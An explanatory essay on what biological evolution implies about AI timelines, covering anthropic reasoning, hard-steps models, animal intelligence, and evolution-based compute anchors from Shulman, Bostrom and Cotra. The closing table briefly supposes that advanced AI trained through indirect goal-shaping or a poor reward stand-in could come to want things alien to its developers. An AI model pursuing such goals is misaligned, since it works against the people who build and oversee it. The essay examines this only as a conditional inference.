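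Biological evolution gives us much less evidence about how soon engineers will build intelligent machines. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two ways to argue from evolution that engineers will succeed. One is that a problem solved by a blind process can't be extremely hard, so clever engineers will solve it by some method of their own. This argument needs independent evidence that the engineers are capable enough. The other is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the relevant evolution. This one needs an estimate of the computation required. Both also assume that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve.

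### Why our own existence is weak evidence

That assumption is difficult to check, because only intelligent beings can ask the question. Whether life leads to human-level intelligence on most planets where it appears or on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, every evolved civilisation will find that evolution produced it. Similarly, a survey of lottery winners would show that everyone in it had won, whatever the odds.

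How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. Ten people wake in numbered rooms if a fair coin lands heads, and a thousand do if it lands tails. You wake and learn that your room number is between 1 and 10.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. Heads would certainly put you in the first ten rooms, while tails would do so only one time in a hundred, so once you learn you are in one of them, the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. That made tails a hundred times more likely than heads before you learned your room number, so the two effects cancel and heads and tails are equally likely.

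The two rules lead to very different conclusions about how easily intelligence evolves. Under self-sampling, our existence is no evidence either way, because all observers come from planets where intelligence evolved. Self-indication makes easy evolution about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times likelier than before, because easy evolution would produce that many times more observers like us. Almost no contrary evidence could outweigh such a factor, and Shulman and Bostrom accept that many people will object to settling a question about biology this way. Under self-indication, anyone who sees even the slightest chance that infinitely many observers like us exist must also become certain that they do. People who reject self-indication need evidence other than our existence alone.

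### Ravens, octopuses and hard steps

Other clever animals provide some of that evidence, because human observers could have existed without them. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved good memories and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, can bend wire into hooks. Complex learning evolved several times, so it was probably not an extraordinary fluke once nervous systems existed.

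This evidence has gaps. No other lineage has reached human-level intelligence, though humans may have prevented others from doing so by taking over the planet. Octopus brains may work in a way that doesn't scale up to human-level thought, just as a chess program can't be extended into a general reasoner. All these animals, like people, also inherited nerve cells from a common ancestor. Nervous systems evolved only once on Earth, so the intelligence of octopuses doesn't show whether that step was likely or took incredible luck.

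The timing of human evolution gives a different kind of clue. Suppose many people each have an hour to pick several locks by trial and error. Those who succeed open an easy lock in about the usual time. But they take about as long to open a lock that would normally take ten hours as one that would normally take a million years, because anyone who was slower ran out of time.

Biologists can apply this to evolution by calling a step "hard" if it would normally take longer than the period in which a planet can support life. In the simplest model, the chance of completing n hard steps by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Suppose Earth can support life for 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion remain. People then appeared after 80 per cent of the available time, and among planets where intelligence evolves at all, the share that would manage it at least this early is

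(4.4 / 5.5)ⁿ = 0.8ⁿ

With seven hard steps, the share is 21 per cent, a figure Shulman and Bostrom report from the economist Robin Hanson. With 20 it is about 1 per cent, and with 100 about two in ten billion. Evolution on Earth therefore probably didn't depend on a long series of hard steps. The model also implies that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since people and chimpanzees shared an ancestor.

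The formula limits the number of hard steps but not their difficulty. A single step with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would leave the same pattern as one that was only slightly hard. But if that step was an early one, such as the origin of life or of complex cells, engineers can avoid it because they already have computers.

Progress in AI is better evidence about what engineering can achieve than biological evolution is. Human observers were bound to find that intelligence had evolved in their own past, however unlikely that was. Their existence did not guarantee that computers would write software, so this and other abilities that engineers have already built are evidence without the same selection effect.

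### The cost of repeating evolution

Shulman and Bostrom also estimated the computing power needed to rerun the evolution of nervous systems. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects with 100,000 neurons each, then multiplied by ten to cover other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. They estimated that simulating a billion years of this activity in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how much detail each neuron needs, although multiplying their inputs gives a low end nearer 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10¹⁶ operations per second.

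Cotra used a similar idea eight years later as one of several "biological anchors" for estimating the computation needed to train a transformative AI system. Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 320 million years, by 10²⁵ operations per second to get 10⁴¹ operations. For comparison, computing for a year at the speeds in Shulman and Bostrom's range would take between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations.

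The number could be much too low, so it is not a safe upper limit, even for someone willing to copy evolution exactly. Sempere (2022) objects in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that it covers computation in animals' brains but leaves out the world around them. Evolution already had a physical world to work with, but a programmer would have to simulate one. If the surroundings took a thousand times as much computation as the brains, the total would be 10⁴⁴. And if intelligence evolves on only a few of the planets that have life, a faithful rerun of one planet's history would probably fail to produce it.

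The estimate could also be far too high. Evolution selected for immune systems, digestion and many other traits besides intelligence, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. An engineer could avoid much of this waste and use a simple artificial environment instead of a realistic one. Shulman and Bostrom say this might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they know of no good way to choose between these figures. Modern developers also use gradient descent, which avoids much of the inefficiency of random mutation.

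Cotra's other anchors show how much the estimate depends on the choice of analogy. Her evolution anchor assumes that engineers' methods are about as efficient as natural selection. If training is instead like a human lifetime, the calculation starts with a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations per second for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ operations. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand, to 10²⁷, because current methods seemed less efficient than human learning. Another anchor, which assumes that the AI has as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes, gives 3 × 10³³. The evolution and lifetime estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁴, and measuring brains could not settle which analogy is right.

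Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10 per cent in her forecast, though Sempere finds the underlying idea persuasive and treats it as an important bound. Later events have made it look less important still. Astral Codex Ten, looking back in 2026, reports that keeping only the anchor for a human brain working on tasks of hours to days would barely change the forecast. (The article gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵, ten thousand times Cotra's median.)

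The forecast, centred on the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late, mainly because algorithms improved by about 200 per cent a year instead of the expected 30. Together with growth in hardware and spending, this raised effective computation, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6. Starting from the roughly 10²³ operations GPT-3 used in 2020, effective computation would take about 32 years to reach 10⁴¹ at the slower rate and about 17 at the faster rate. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress, which has nothing to do with animals, would bring even the evolution-based date forward by about 13 years.

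### Which inferences hold

| Inference from biological evolution | Verdict | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence can arise without a designer's foresight | Holds | Human brains evolved |
| Selecting for one result can produce minds that want another | Holds | People seldom aim at inclusive genetic fitness |
| Advanced AI will want things alien to its developers | Conditional | Training must shape goals as indirectly as the genome does, or reward a poor stand-in |
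| AI's abilities will leap as human abilities did | Conditional | AI systems must be losing a great deal of learning that they could suddenly start to keep |
| Intelligence is fairly easy to evolve | Conditional | The self-indication assumption must hold, or the steps that octopuses and crows don't test must also have been easy |
| Engineers will soon match human intelligence because evolution produced it | Fails | The speed of engineering needs evidence of its own |
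| Training advanced AI will cost about as much computation as evolution did | Fails | Engineers need not repeat evolution, and nobody knows its cost within many factors of ten |
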